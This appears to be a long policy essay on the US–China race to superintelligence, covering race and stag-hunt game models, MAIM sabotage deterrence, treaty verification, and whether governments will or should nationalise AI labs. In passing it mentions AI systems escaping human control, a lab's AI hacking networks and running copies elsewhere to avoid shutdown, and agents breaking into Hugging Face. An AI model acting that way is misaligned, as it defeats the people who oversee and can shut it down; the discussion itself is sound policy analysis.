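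In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this trade-off. Each team has some capability and gives up part of it to take precautions, and the team with the most left over wins. If there are two teams and each knows the other's capability, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without letting the other overtake it. This gives

chance of avoiding disaster = lead / enmity

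up to a maximum of 1. On the model's scale, complete safety costs one unit of capability. Enmity is 1 if a team thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and 0 if it does not care who wins. A lead of 0.3 therefore gives a 30% chance of avoiding disaster between bitter enemies and a 60% chance if enmity is only 0.5.

The model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead makes a team safer, but it also shows that hostility between teams reduces this benefit. The danger also rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows its rival is close has a reason to take fewer precautions.

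The current American lead of a few months would not leave much time for safety work. A longer lead would leave more, but on Katzke and Futerman's assumptions it would also give China more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues say that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting American safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that Washington would use its lead for safety, though it could instead use it to get further ahead.

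### When restraint is stable

A simple game shows how the risk of catastrophe affects the decision to race. Suppose two states each choose whether to race. A state gets 1 if it wins, 0 if its rival wins and −1 if there is a catastrophe. If neither races, each gets 0.6. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, they are equally likely to win.

If the risk of catastrophe is 10% when one state races, racing alone is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the risk is 20% when both race, racing is worth 0.8/2 − 0.2 = 0.2 to each. The table compares these risks with higher ones.

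| What the two states do | Value to the first state if the risk is 10% with one racer, 20% with two | Value if the risk is 30% with one racer, 40% with two |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The first races alone | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Both race | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| The rival races alone | −0.1 | −0.3 |

With the lower risks, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.2, although each would get 0.6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the higher risks, a state still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race, but it prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, because 0.6 is better than 0.4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and give up on it if they doubt each other. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk from a lone racer passes 20%.

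Katzke and Futerman call the second game a trust dilemma and think it is the right model of a race to superintelligence. How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on how much better joint restraint is than racing alone, and on how much the state loses if it holds back while its rival races. In the right-hand column, the first difference is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the second is also 0.2. Since they are equal, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

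They argue that because a race is so dangerous, verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". With their illustrative values of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. But they also assume that a state fears nothing more than being at an adversary's mercy. If the rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe and counts as −1 instead of 0, the required confidence in the right-hand column rises from 50% to 75%, so verification has to be better the more decisive the prize is.

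Governments will act on the risks they believe in. If one government expects the lower risks and its rival expects the higher ones, the first will race and the rival will follow, so the less worried government decides for both.

Progress in safety can also make states more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share solutions to the control problem, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This would help in a race that was going to happen anyway. But if safety research cut the risks from those in the right-hand column to those in the left, it would also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that trusted each other would then race, and their payoffs would fall from 0.6 each to 0.2 each. This is a reason to combine shared safety research with an agreement rather than to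 withhold it.

### RAND's models of the race

In the game above, states can choose not to build superintelligence. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, assume instead that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. Each chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost c. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x of coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

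(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt, which they call a coordination game, if c is larger. Suppose that A − B is 1 and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. The gain from accelerating is then 0.3, so restraint can be stable only if the shared cost is above 0.3.

In this model, countries could also prevent a race by making it less bad to lose. If the winner shared enough of the benefits to halve the gap between A and B, the gain from accelerating would fall to 0.15. But a country with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share, so this works best when the prize is not decisive.

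Their model also makes racing look more attractive once a rival has started. In it, a single accelerating country causes the whole cost c, so a second adds no further cost by joining in. If a second racer added enough risk, a state might do better to stay out. In the earlier game, if the risk were 30% with one racer and 60% with two, racing would be worth −0.4 and holding back −0.3.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance q that AGI arrives in each. While it has not arrived, countries earn ordinary returns from AI. If each chooses one pace and keeps to it, restraint is stable when

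(q / (1 − q)) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)

is less than the extra return per round from restraint. With the numbers above and a cost of 0.1, the second bracket is 0.2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to earn only about 0.02 more per round than accelerating alone. At 50% it has to earn 0.2 more. An agreement that was easy to keep while AGI seemed distant could therefore collapse as it came near. Threatening to retaliate in later rounds helps less as well, because AGI may arrive first and end the game.

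In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) models a rivalry in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in his basic model both choose sabotage. Adding wonder weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

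In both RAND models, restraint depends on a shared fear of what AI might do. The models cannot establish how large that risk is, and the two governments may estimate it differently.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM, which uses the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. If the United States or China tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, the other could begin with espionage and covert interference in training runs. If this failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the power and cooling of data centres and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

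A rival would have reason to carry out the threat whether or not it expected the project to stay under control, because a controlled superintelligence would put it at the leader's mercy and an uncontrolled one would endanger everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is so much easier than building superintelligence that the leading AI powers are already in a state of MAIM. To make the standoff more stable, they recommend that states agree on the steps of escalation, build large data centres away from cities and let others inspect them.

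In the left-hand column of the earlier table, a state that holds back while its rival races gets −0.1. Suppose sabotage were certain to stop the rival and restore joint restraint, worth 0.6, but might start a war as bad as losing control. Sabotage would be worthwhile if the chance of such a war was below about 44%. So a state that believed the prize was decisive might accept a very high risk of war.

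Deterrence also requires the leader to expect the sabotage to work. Racing alone is worth 0.8 in the same column. Suppose successful sabotage would leave the racer with 0.5, a little less than joint restraint because its equipment would be wrecked. The leader would still do better by racing unless the sabotage had more than a two-thirds chance of success.

Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also find it unclear whether cyberattacks would work. A country with many data centres could move its work from one to another and rebuild what it lost. But Katzke and Futerman point out that a project would be easier to attack if a government had concentrated it at a few secure sites to keep out spies. Covert sabotage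 might also delay a project by months, which would matter a great deal if the lead was only months long.

Detection is a harder problem. Satellite images can show a new data centre but not an improved algorithm, and AI systems automating AI research could run on the same chips as a company's ordinary products. A government could miss the start of an intelligence explosion if it relied on satellites, or attack a harmless project if it relied on rumours.

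States also have no obvious point at which to act. AI improves a little with each release, so whoever is ahead can always take another small step and claim that it is not worth a war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an "ostensibly harmless activity". They add that either might still run that risk if the alternative was a rival's decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

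This makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. A state that threatens nuclear retaliation has to act only after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, it would have to attack preventively, on uncertain evidence. The target might not know whether a cyberattack on a power station was a limited warning or the start of a war.

Supporters of MAIM reply that the danger exists with or without a doctrine. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that clear rules would channel an impulse towards sabotage that states would have anyway. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly presents the theory as a forecast of what frightened great powers would do. The forecast is more convincing than the claim that the result would be stable, because fear can lead states to sabotage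 each other even if the threat of sabotage deters no one.

### Whether a treaty could hold

States could avoid relying on sabotage if they agreed not to build superintelligence. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner dismisses such an agreement because "breakout" is too easy. In nuclear arms control, breakout means abandoning an agreement and building a weapon before others can respond. He thinks that in a close race, each side will be too tempted to start an intelligence explosion, and too afraid that the other will start one first, to keep the agreement.

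Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns against unbridled competition in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* and favours verifying how states use computing power. Computing power is the natural thing to inspect because a frontier training run needs large buildings, a lot of electricity and specialised chips. Katzke and Futerman would combine satellite surveillance with whistleblowers, independent auditors and controls built into the chips, so that anyone cheating would have to evade all of them.

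Suppose a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips four months. A state that had secretly kept 10,000 would need 40 months, which would give others a good chance of finding out. But if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a run started a year later would need only about 13 months on the same 10,000 chips, and one started two years later about four and a half. A treaty that limited chips would become weaker each year unless it also slowed research or kept lowering its limits. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

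A government could also break out openly, by leaving the agreement and taking over civilian data centres. Better inspection would not prevent this. Other states could discourage it by threatening to disable the data centres, so a treaty might need something like MAIM to enforce it. Katzke and Futerman think fear of such a conflict may be enough to enforce the treaty. This is plausible if breakout takes a year, but much less so if it takes a few weeks, because other states might not respond in time.

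Katzke and Futerman also draw on research into why arms control is rare. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but a state will not admit them if they would learn too much about its other weapons. Agreements are easiest when inspectors can tell the forbidden technology from its civilian uses and when the rest of the economy and the armed forces do not depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would meet both, because its training clusters would be unusually large and nobody would yet depend on its product.

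That distinction was easier to draw in 2024. Frontier labs now use their commercial models to do AI research, so the systems that might start an intelligence explosion are already on sale and in wide use. Inspectors could still measure how much computing power a company used for research, but they would have to look inside its data centres. They should also report whether a state is complying without revealing how capable its systems are, since knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

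Abraham and colleagues offer nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as precedents for restraint between adversaries. The Convention is a poor precedent. It has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it in 1972. Cold War nuclear agreements worked better, partly because satellites could count missile silos. Each side could also survive some cheating, because a few extra missiles would not have given the other a decisive advantage, whereas a single hidden superintelligence might.

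Aschenbrenner is therefore right that a treaty would be fragile once both sides were close to superintelligence and believed the first to reach it would win. His claim is much weaker for an agreement made earlier, while a large training run still takes months and many chips. An early agreement would also give governments time to come to trust the inspections before they had to depend on them.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

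*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whichever country was ahead. This policy draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and requires neither winning the race nor a rival's consent. Mazarr also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint and steps to reassure the other side.

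In the earlier game, such a policy raises the value of coming second. A state that could survive its rival's victory would lose less by holding back, so it would need less trust in its rival to do so. Preparing for accidents could also be an advantage in itself. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares competition in AI to a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. The country with the best models could fall behind if it handled those problems badly.

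Rideout makes the most sense if the leader's superiority is temporary or limited. Protected power supplies, backup communications and defences against drones would help a country endure a few years at a disadvantage. They would be far less useful against a system that could disarm the country within weeks, or against one that had escaped human control. A resilient AI industry would also be harder to sabotage, so measures that made it safer for the United States to come second could weaken China's ability to deter the United States from trying to come first.

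## The prediction that governments will take charge

Governments might take over AGI development whether or not racing is wise. Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will, because he thinks officials will come to see superintelligence as a decisive military technology. His forecast is the most detailed argument that a decisive race would make states its central players.

### Aschenbrenner's timetable

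In Situational Awareness, he expects each leap in capability to persuade more people. By 2025 or 2026, AI would beat PhDs at raw problem-solving and earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. A frightening demonstration would follow, such as an AI that helped a novice make a biological weapon or hacked critical systems on its own. The discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs might add to the alarm. The mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and a government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He expects the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029.

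OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which was a mild version of the demonstration he had in mind. No government project to build AGI had followed by early October, but his deadline had not yet passed.

Aschenbrenner compares the sudden change of mood he expects to the start of the Covid pandemic. In late February 2020, he recalls, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. So governments can act very quickly once a danger is obvious. But closing theatres and sending out money required little new expertise, and for vaccines the American government mostly paid drug companies to do the work. A late response to Covid also still saved lives, whereas a government that responded to a decisive race after somebody had won it might achieve nothing.

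The Manhattan Project started much more slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Officials set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and got only $6,000 (about $135,000 in today's money). In 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, the month the United States entered the war and 28 months after Einstein's letter.

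Aschenbrenner takes this as evidence that the government will get involved, but late. A single precedent can't settle how late, especially since it isn't obvious when to start counting the delay. If officials became alarmed at the end of 2026 and then took another 28 months, the project would start in April 2029, by which time he expects the intelligence explosion to have begun. Counting instead from November 2024, when the USCC called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", gives March 2027, which fits his forecast well.

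Officials in 1939 also had less to fear from waiting. An atomic bomb needed enormous plants that only a government would pay for, so no American company was going to build one while officials hesitated. Today companies are already trying to build AGI, and the government would have to take over an existing industry rather than start a new one.

Aschenbrenner treats it as inevitable that the national security state will get heavily involved "in one form or another", though he is uncertain when. That wording is rather open, and might cover either a few large defence contracts or a single national laboratory.

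### From customer to owner

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, describe the possibilities in more detail. They list thirteen sets of policy levers, most of them running from light supervision to something close to full control. The main grades, with their precedents, are:

| Government's role | What it could do | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buy AI systems or commission them for its own use | Contracts with Palantir |
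| Regulator | License models or approve large training runs | Approval of new drugs |
| Resident supervisor | Station permanent officials inside the labs | Inspectors at nuclear power stations |
| Co-manager | Appoint directors or executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Holder of a golden share | Veto major decisions without owning most of the company | Privatised companies |
| Majority owner | Outvote all other shareholders | General Motors, 2009 |
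| Sole owner | Buy out every shareholder | Conrail, 1976 |

A government that can refuse permission for a training run may be a central player even if it owns no shares. A government can also own most of a company without playing a central role in it, as when the American government took 61% of General Motors in 2009 and then mostly left its managers to run it.

Cheng and Katzke, who present their work as a forecast, not advice, expect the government to adopt these measures one at a time as its worries grow, and to buy the labs only as a last resort. Microsoft, Google and Meta would be hard to buy because each is worth more than $1 trillion and their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business. American officials also tend to believe that private competition produced the country's lead. In one scenario, China develops swarms of autonomous drones in 2029, and Washington responds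 by putting representatives on the labs' boards and requiring security clearances. The government buys a company outright only in a scenario set in 2035, after a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses.

A commenter called Akash objected that a government very concerned about superintelligence would find a way round these legal and economic obstacles. The reply under *Soft Nationalization* was that owning AI is different from controlling it, and that officials might take three to five years to become that concerned, during which they would try milder measures. Akash is right that a fall in share prices would not deter a frightened government, but that does not give the government a reason to own the companies.

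Aschenbrenner's preferred arrangement, contracts or a joint venture, also stops short of government ownership. He disagrees with Cheng and Katzke mainly about whether, and how soon, Washington will combine the labs into one project. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* likewise warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure the question. It predicts that whether either country nationalizes its labs will depend on how its government perceives the risk and on leaps in AI development.

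### Four further premises

Even if the race is decisive, states will be its central players only if four other things are true:

1. Governments recognise the stakes in time to act.
2. Their wish to control AI outweighs their other aims.
3. They have the means to take control.
4. No company reaches the decisive point before they do.

The prediction can be far from certain even if each of its four premises is likely. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 41%. At 90% each, it is 66%, and at 99% each, it is 96%.

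### Whether governments would notice in time

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he warns that a dramatic breakthrough could therefore catch governments unprepared. A lab that kept its best system for its own research would give them even less to react to.

Political attention has tended to build over years. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, found that AI barely came up in Congress before 2016. A Senate committee held the first hearing devoted to AI that November. Members of Congress introduced six AI bills in 2017 and 2018, two of them about self-driving cars.

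Officials could act without believing in superintelligence, though. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but proof of one serious theft might be enough to prompt strict security rules. Aschenbrenner thinks such a discovery will fairly likely be a major trigger for the government project he predicts. But a theft would be a better reason to guard the labs than to merge them, so officials concerned only about spying might stop at guards and background checks.

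Governments' time to act runs from the first sign they would take seriously to the point at which nobody could stop the leader. If that is six months, a government that moves as fast as Congress did over Covid has time to spare, while one that moves at the pace of 1939 is almost two years late.

### What else governments want

Taking control of AI would conflict with other things governments care about, including growth, tax revenue and the value of pensions. Leung calls AI a "civilian-first" technology. The US government was interested in it mainly for its economic value until about 2014, when the Pentagon made it central to a new strategy for keeping America's military lead. Ministries and voters who benefit from commercial AI have reason to resist a military takeover.

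War can override all of this. In February 1942, two months after Pearl Harbor, the American government stopped carmakers from producing civilian cars so that their factories could make tanks and aircraft. Nobody knows whether forecasts of superintelligence, or even a frightening demonstration of it, would have the same effect as an attack.

The American lead over China is about four to seven months. If merging the labs disrupted their research for half a year, Washington could lose the lead it had acted to protect. Officials who believe the race is decisive and every month counts therefore have a reason not to reorganise the labs in the middle of it, though they also have a reason to secure them and demand access to their systems. Aschenbrenner sees part of this problem, and argues that if a project is going to happen anyway, it should start early.

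### Money, law and people

American companies spend far more on AI than their government does. The government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to Segal, while private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. He also cites researchers at OpenAI, who wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, though not all of it was for AI.

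In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run a government project could carry out. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP, which would now be about $122 billion a year. NASA took 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme, or about $244 billion. They calculated that three years of spending at the Apollo level would pay for a training run of 1.2 × 10^29 calculations. For a second estimate, they extrapolated the chip company Nvidia's sales and assumed that one project got most of the American total. This gave 3 × 10^29 calculations on the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips.

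Berg and Ho estimated that a government project could train a model with about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, and it would come roughly two years ahead of the trend. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply this from gas-fired power stations that companies already planned to open in 2027. They assumed the project would have ample political support, and they did not predict that it would happen.

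The four companies plan to spend about three times the Apollo figure in 2026 alone, so public money on that scale would now make less difference. But a government could still pool the companies' resources. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI computing under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have, equal to about a year of growth. The federal government spends around $7 trillion a year, but it would not need to buy the data centres to do this, because most of them are in the United States.

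The US government can also use the Defense Production Act to require companies to put its orders first. Berg and Ho note that it invoked the Act more than 100 times during the pandemic. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues that frontier labs increasingly resemble heavy industry because they control land, grid connections, gas turbines and huge amounts of computing power. Governments have long redirected that sort of capital, though usually by making it profitable for companies to cooperate.

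The law also limits the president's power to seize companies. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Staff would be harder to requisition than buildings, because a government can easily post guards at a data centre but cannot make researchers do good work for it. Cheng and Katzke point out that forcing them to try would amount to conscription. Washington therefore has the means to stop a lab or supervise it closely, but would find it much harder to run one well.

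### How states fared with earlier technologies

Leung studied aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, three technologies that promised both wealth and military strength. In each, companies gradually replaced the American government as the main funder of research. When security fears arose later, the government tried to regain influence through the law, especially export controls, with much more success in some industries than in others.

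The US government kept strong control over aerospace. The American space industry began as a defence programme, and its companies could not survive without government orders. Leung noted in 2019 that even SpaceX and Blue Origin were competing for NASA contracts alongside Boeing and Lockheed Martin. SpaceX has since built a large commercial business in satellite internet, which makes it less dependent on the government.

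The government had less success with cryptography, the science of codes. The National Security Agency had developed it in secret until university researchers began to publish their own work in the 1970s. Officials then restricted exports, used secrecy orders to seize patents, and promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device designed to let the government read messages. By 2000 companies had won looser export rules, and they later fended off most demands to decrypt their customers' data. Some quietly cooperated, while others fought in public.

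Unlike cryptography and aerospace, AI began as a civilian technology, but it otherwise looks more like cryptography than aerospace. The labs do not depend on the state as a customer, and anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them. AI is easier to police than cryptography, however, because training a frontier model takes a vast data centre, while one person can write an encryption program on a laptop.

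Leung predicted that the American government would increasingly constrain AI companies, and she rejected the idea that they had become too big to regulate. She expected it to use export controls, and since 2022 Washington has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. She also expected companies to split over military work. Google had already pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after more than 4,000 employees protested, and the defence company Anduril then began working on it. These predictions have held up well, but they involve less government control than Aschenbrenner's. Export controls affect who can build AI abroad, but they leave American labs to decide what to train. Leung also warned that her method cannot foresee exceptional events, and said that the rise of unprecedentedly powerful AI companies might be one.

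Nuclear weapons and the internet are opposite extremes of state control. Governments built the first atomic bombs, which required scarce materials and had no private market. American companies still make components for nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner notes that they are not allowed to possess a finished one. The internet also began with government money, but in 1995 the American government retired the publicly funded network at its core and left the traffic to commercial operators. The armed forces came to depend on the internet without the state having to run it.

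Armies depend on electricity and computers too, and Washington has not taken over those industries. It can buy ordinary inputs on the open market and keep only the last steps of production secret, such as the design of a stealth bomber. AI could follow this pattern if a general model needed a lot of classified data and special engineering before it was useful as a weapon. If anyone with the weights could tell the model to plan and carry out an attack, the model itself would be a weapon, and much more comparable to the atomic bomb. People who expect the race to be decisive generally have this second kind of model in mind, which gives them some reason to expect tighter state control than in most of these cases.

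### Whether a company could get there first

The political analyst Ian Bremmer argues that big technology companies are already geopolitical powers. In an essay that Segal quotes, he writes that they "exercise a form of sovereignty over a rapidly expanding realm", meaning digital space. Segal adds that AI companies could set technical and safety standards before governments do, or cut off a weaker state's access to models and computing power in a tax dispute. Elon Musk gave a wartime example of such power in 2023, when he said he had refused a request to switch on SpaceX's Starlink service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet.

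The usual reply is that states still control the law, the territory and the means of force. A data centre can't easily be moved abroad. It needs permits, electricity and imported chips, and its owners rely on courts to enforce their contracts. If an American lab can cut off a small country, that is partly because the US government allows it, and the government could also order the lab to do it. In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon punished the company by labelling it a supply chain risk, although American forces were relying on its Claude model in operations in Iran at the time.

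For now the reply is convincing, at least for powerful states, but it would be less convincing for a company that had won a decisive race. Suppose a lab automates its research in January and tells officials, truthfully, that its engineers have become more productive. It sells its weaker models and keeps the best for itself. By June its systems can break into almost any network, and by August its executives could paralyse any agency that tried to shut the lab down. Meanwhile the government has bought the lab's products and tightened export controls on chips. The race in this scenario is decisive, but the state is marginal because no official has had any say in what the lab built or what it will do with it.

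Aschenbrenner himself thinks it "quite plausible" that the heads of private labs would be able to overthrow the American government, and that they would not need their employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of the staff. He offers this as a reason for a government project, but it could also make his forecast wrong. He is sure that "the Feds would step in" if a lab developed superintelligence tomorrow, yet by then they might not be able to.

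A company could sideline the state without a coup by giving the government early access to its AI, better weapons and growing tax revenue while keeping the decisions about training and use to itself. Officials who relied on the company's AI for advice might see nothing wrong with the arrangement.

How likely governments are to take charge depends on how the winner would come to dominate. Officials would have many chances to intervene if that took new weapons factories or years of rapid growth, but far fewer if a lab could win by hacking alone. Even then, the police could cut the power to the lab's data centres, provided they acted before it had copies of its AI running elsewhere. The prediction is therefore safer for a slow race that takes place largely in the physical world than for a sudden, software-only victory, the case in which a lead of a few months is most dangerous.

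### Central without a decisive race

States could also become central players if nobody expects a decisive winner. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets. The state would then step in because investors valued the companies at very little, rather than because the labs' work was too powerful to leave in private hands, as Aschenbrenner expects.

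That kind of takeover has precedent. The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 to prevent a financial collapse, though nobody thought they were about to dominate the world. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations places the Trump administration's interventions in private companies in a history of presidents steering investment that goes back to Franklin Roosevelt. A government with that habit might buy stakes in AI companies much as it would in any other industry.

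Fear of accidents or terrorism could also lead governments to take charge. In Cheng and Katzke's scenario for 2035, the government nationalises a biotech startup because its technology is too dangerous for private hands, not to win a race. Nuclear regulators already decide who may build a power station and how its owners must guard it, although no country expects reactors to give it dominance over the others.

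Growing state control over AI is therefore weak evidence that officials believe the race is decisive. The evidence would be stronger if governments were willing to make sacrifices that only this belief could justify, for example by merging rival labs against their will or forbidding them to sell their best models to anyone.

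## The claim that governments ought to take charge

Governments might take control of AGI development even if they shouldn't. In *The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner recommends a government project for four main reasons. It would put superintelligence under a lawful chain of command, protect it from spies, free decisions about safety from commercial pressure, and help the country defend itself against new threats. Each reason reflects a real problem with leaving superintelligence to companies. But these problems justify a government project only if regulation, help with security or outside audits would not be enough, and the project would not create a worse problem of its own.

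### A lawful chain of command

Aschenbrenner objects to giving any chief executive sole command of superintelligence partly because he distrusts the companies' own safeguards. He writes that the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within a week. Courts, constitutions and elected legislatures have restrained governments for much longer. He points out that the American military could already seize power, and that Americans rely on those institutions, not on nuclear-armed private companies, to prevent it.

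Aschenbrenner's list of checks on government also includes generals who refuse illegal orders, but superintelligence could remove that check. Refusals matter because a leader needs many people to cooperate. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, analysts and officials, a president could have an illegal order carried out without any human's cooperation. The institutions Aschenbrenner trusts have never had to restrain a government with such a workforce.

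He could reply that a chief executive would have the same obedient workforce and face fewer checks. That is a good reason for public control over military uses of AI, but the government can have that control without developing the AI. Lockheed Martin, for example, builds fighter jets but has no authority to send them into combat.

The comparison with fighter jets is imperfect, because a jet in the factory can do no harm, whereas a superintelligence could attack computer networks from the lab's data centre. The law would therefore have to cover how labs use their systems internally. For example, it could require two people to approve any sensitive use and give outside auditors access to the logs. If executives could evade the auditors, the government might need officials on site with the power to shut the system down, but it still would not have to run the research.

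### Protection from spies

Aschenbrenner thinks the need for security alone is almost enough to justify a government project. He would have the government guard the data centres, monitor the core researchers constantly, and limit their freedom to leave.

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) answers that the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require them to pay for it. Defence contractors already employ staff with security clearances and handle secrets under government rules. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports compulsory standards and a lot of help from intelligence agencies, but it does not show that the labs have to merge.

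A government project would have one real advantage, which is that it could keep its best model in a single guarded building because it would not need customers. A company that sells access to its best model has to run it in many data centres, which gives thieves more places to steal it from. Keeping the model in one building would be safer but would cost the company most of its revenue. The government could get the same security by paying a company to keep its best model off the market, though this would also give the government a good deal of control.

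### Safety and commercial pressure

If competing labs will not agree to slow down, regulators could try to make them. Aschenbrenner accepts that this might work if AI develops slowly, but he thinks an intelligence explosion would be "more like fighting a war". He imagines officials with ambiguous test results considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the weights.

A government project would remove commercial pressure but might replace it with political pressure. Forethought suggests that a government that merged the labs to beat China would find it harder to justify a pause, even with a longer lead. Competition between companies also helps safety in some ways, since each company has a reason to look for faults in the others' systems and to publish safety research that makes it look responsible.

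Regulation can also be faster than Aschenbrenner implies. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wants oversight of frontier labs to resemble banking regulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary of an interview. Regulators would supervise each lab as a whole instead of approving its products one by one. American regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023 and guaranteed all its deposits by Sunday evening. They could act quickly because they already had the legal powers and knew the bank.

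The same case shows the weakness of this approach. Supervisors had identified some of the bank's problems long before it failed, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them. If regulators waited that long to act on an AI system that was escaping control, they would be too late. They would also need engineers good enough to judge the lab's evidence for themselves. But a government project would need equally good engineers, and nobody outside the project would check their work.

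### Defence against new threats

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring dangers including superhuman hackers, stealthy drones that could attack nuclear forces, engineered diseases and rogue AI systems built by careless developers. He wants the government to use its own superintelligence to develop countermeasures and to stop hostile states and terrorists from building one.

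Only governments can command armies or enforce a ban on other countries' weapons, but they can usually buy the equipment to do so. TBPN Digest reports that Ball would use the Defense Production Act to give the government priority access to computing power in an emergency, without seizing any companies.

Giving the government exclusive control of the best AI might even weaken the country's defences. Private companies own most American power stations, hospitals and software, and they would need good AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them. A government project with no competitors would have less reason to sell its AI to these companies. Wide access helps most with software, because a company can distribute a repair to all its users within days, and less with engineered diseases, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than an infection takes to spread.

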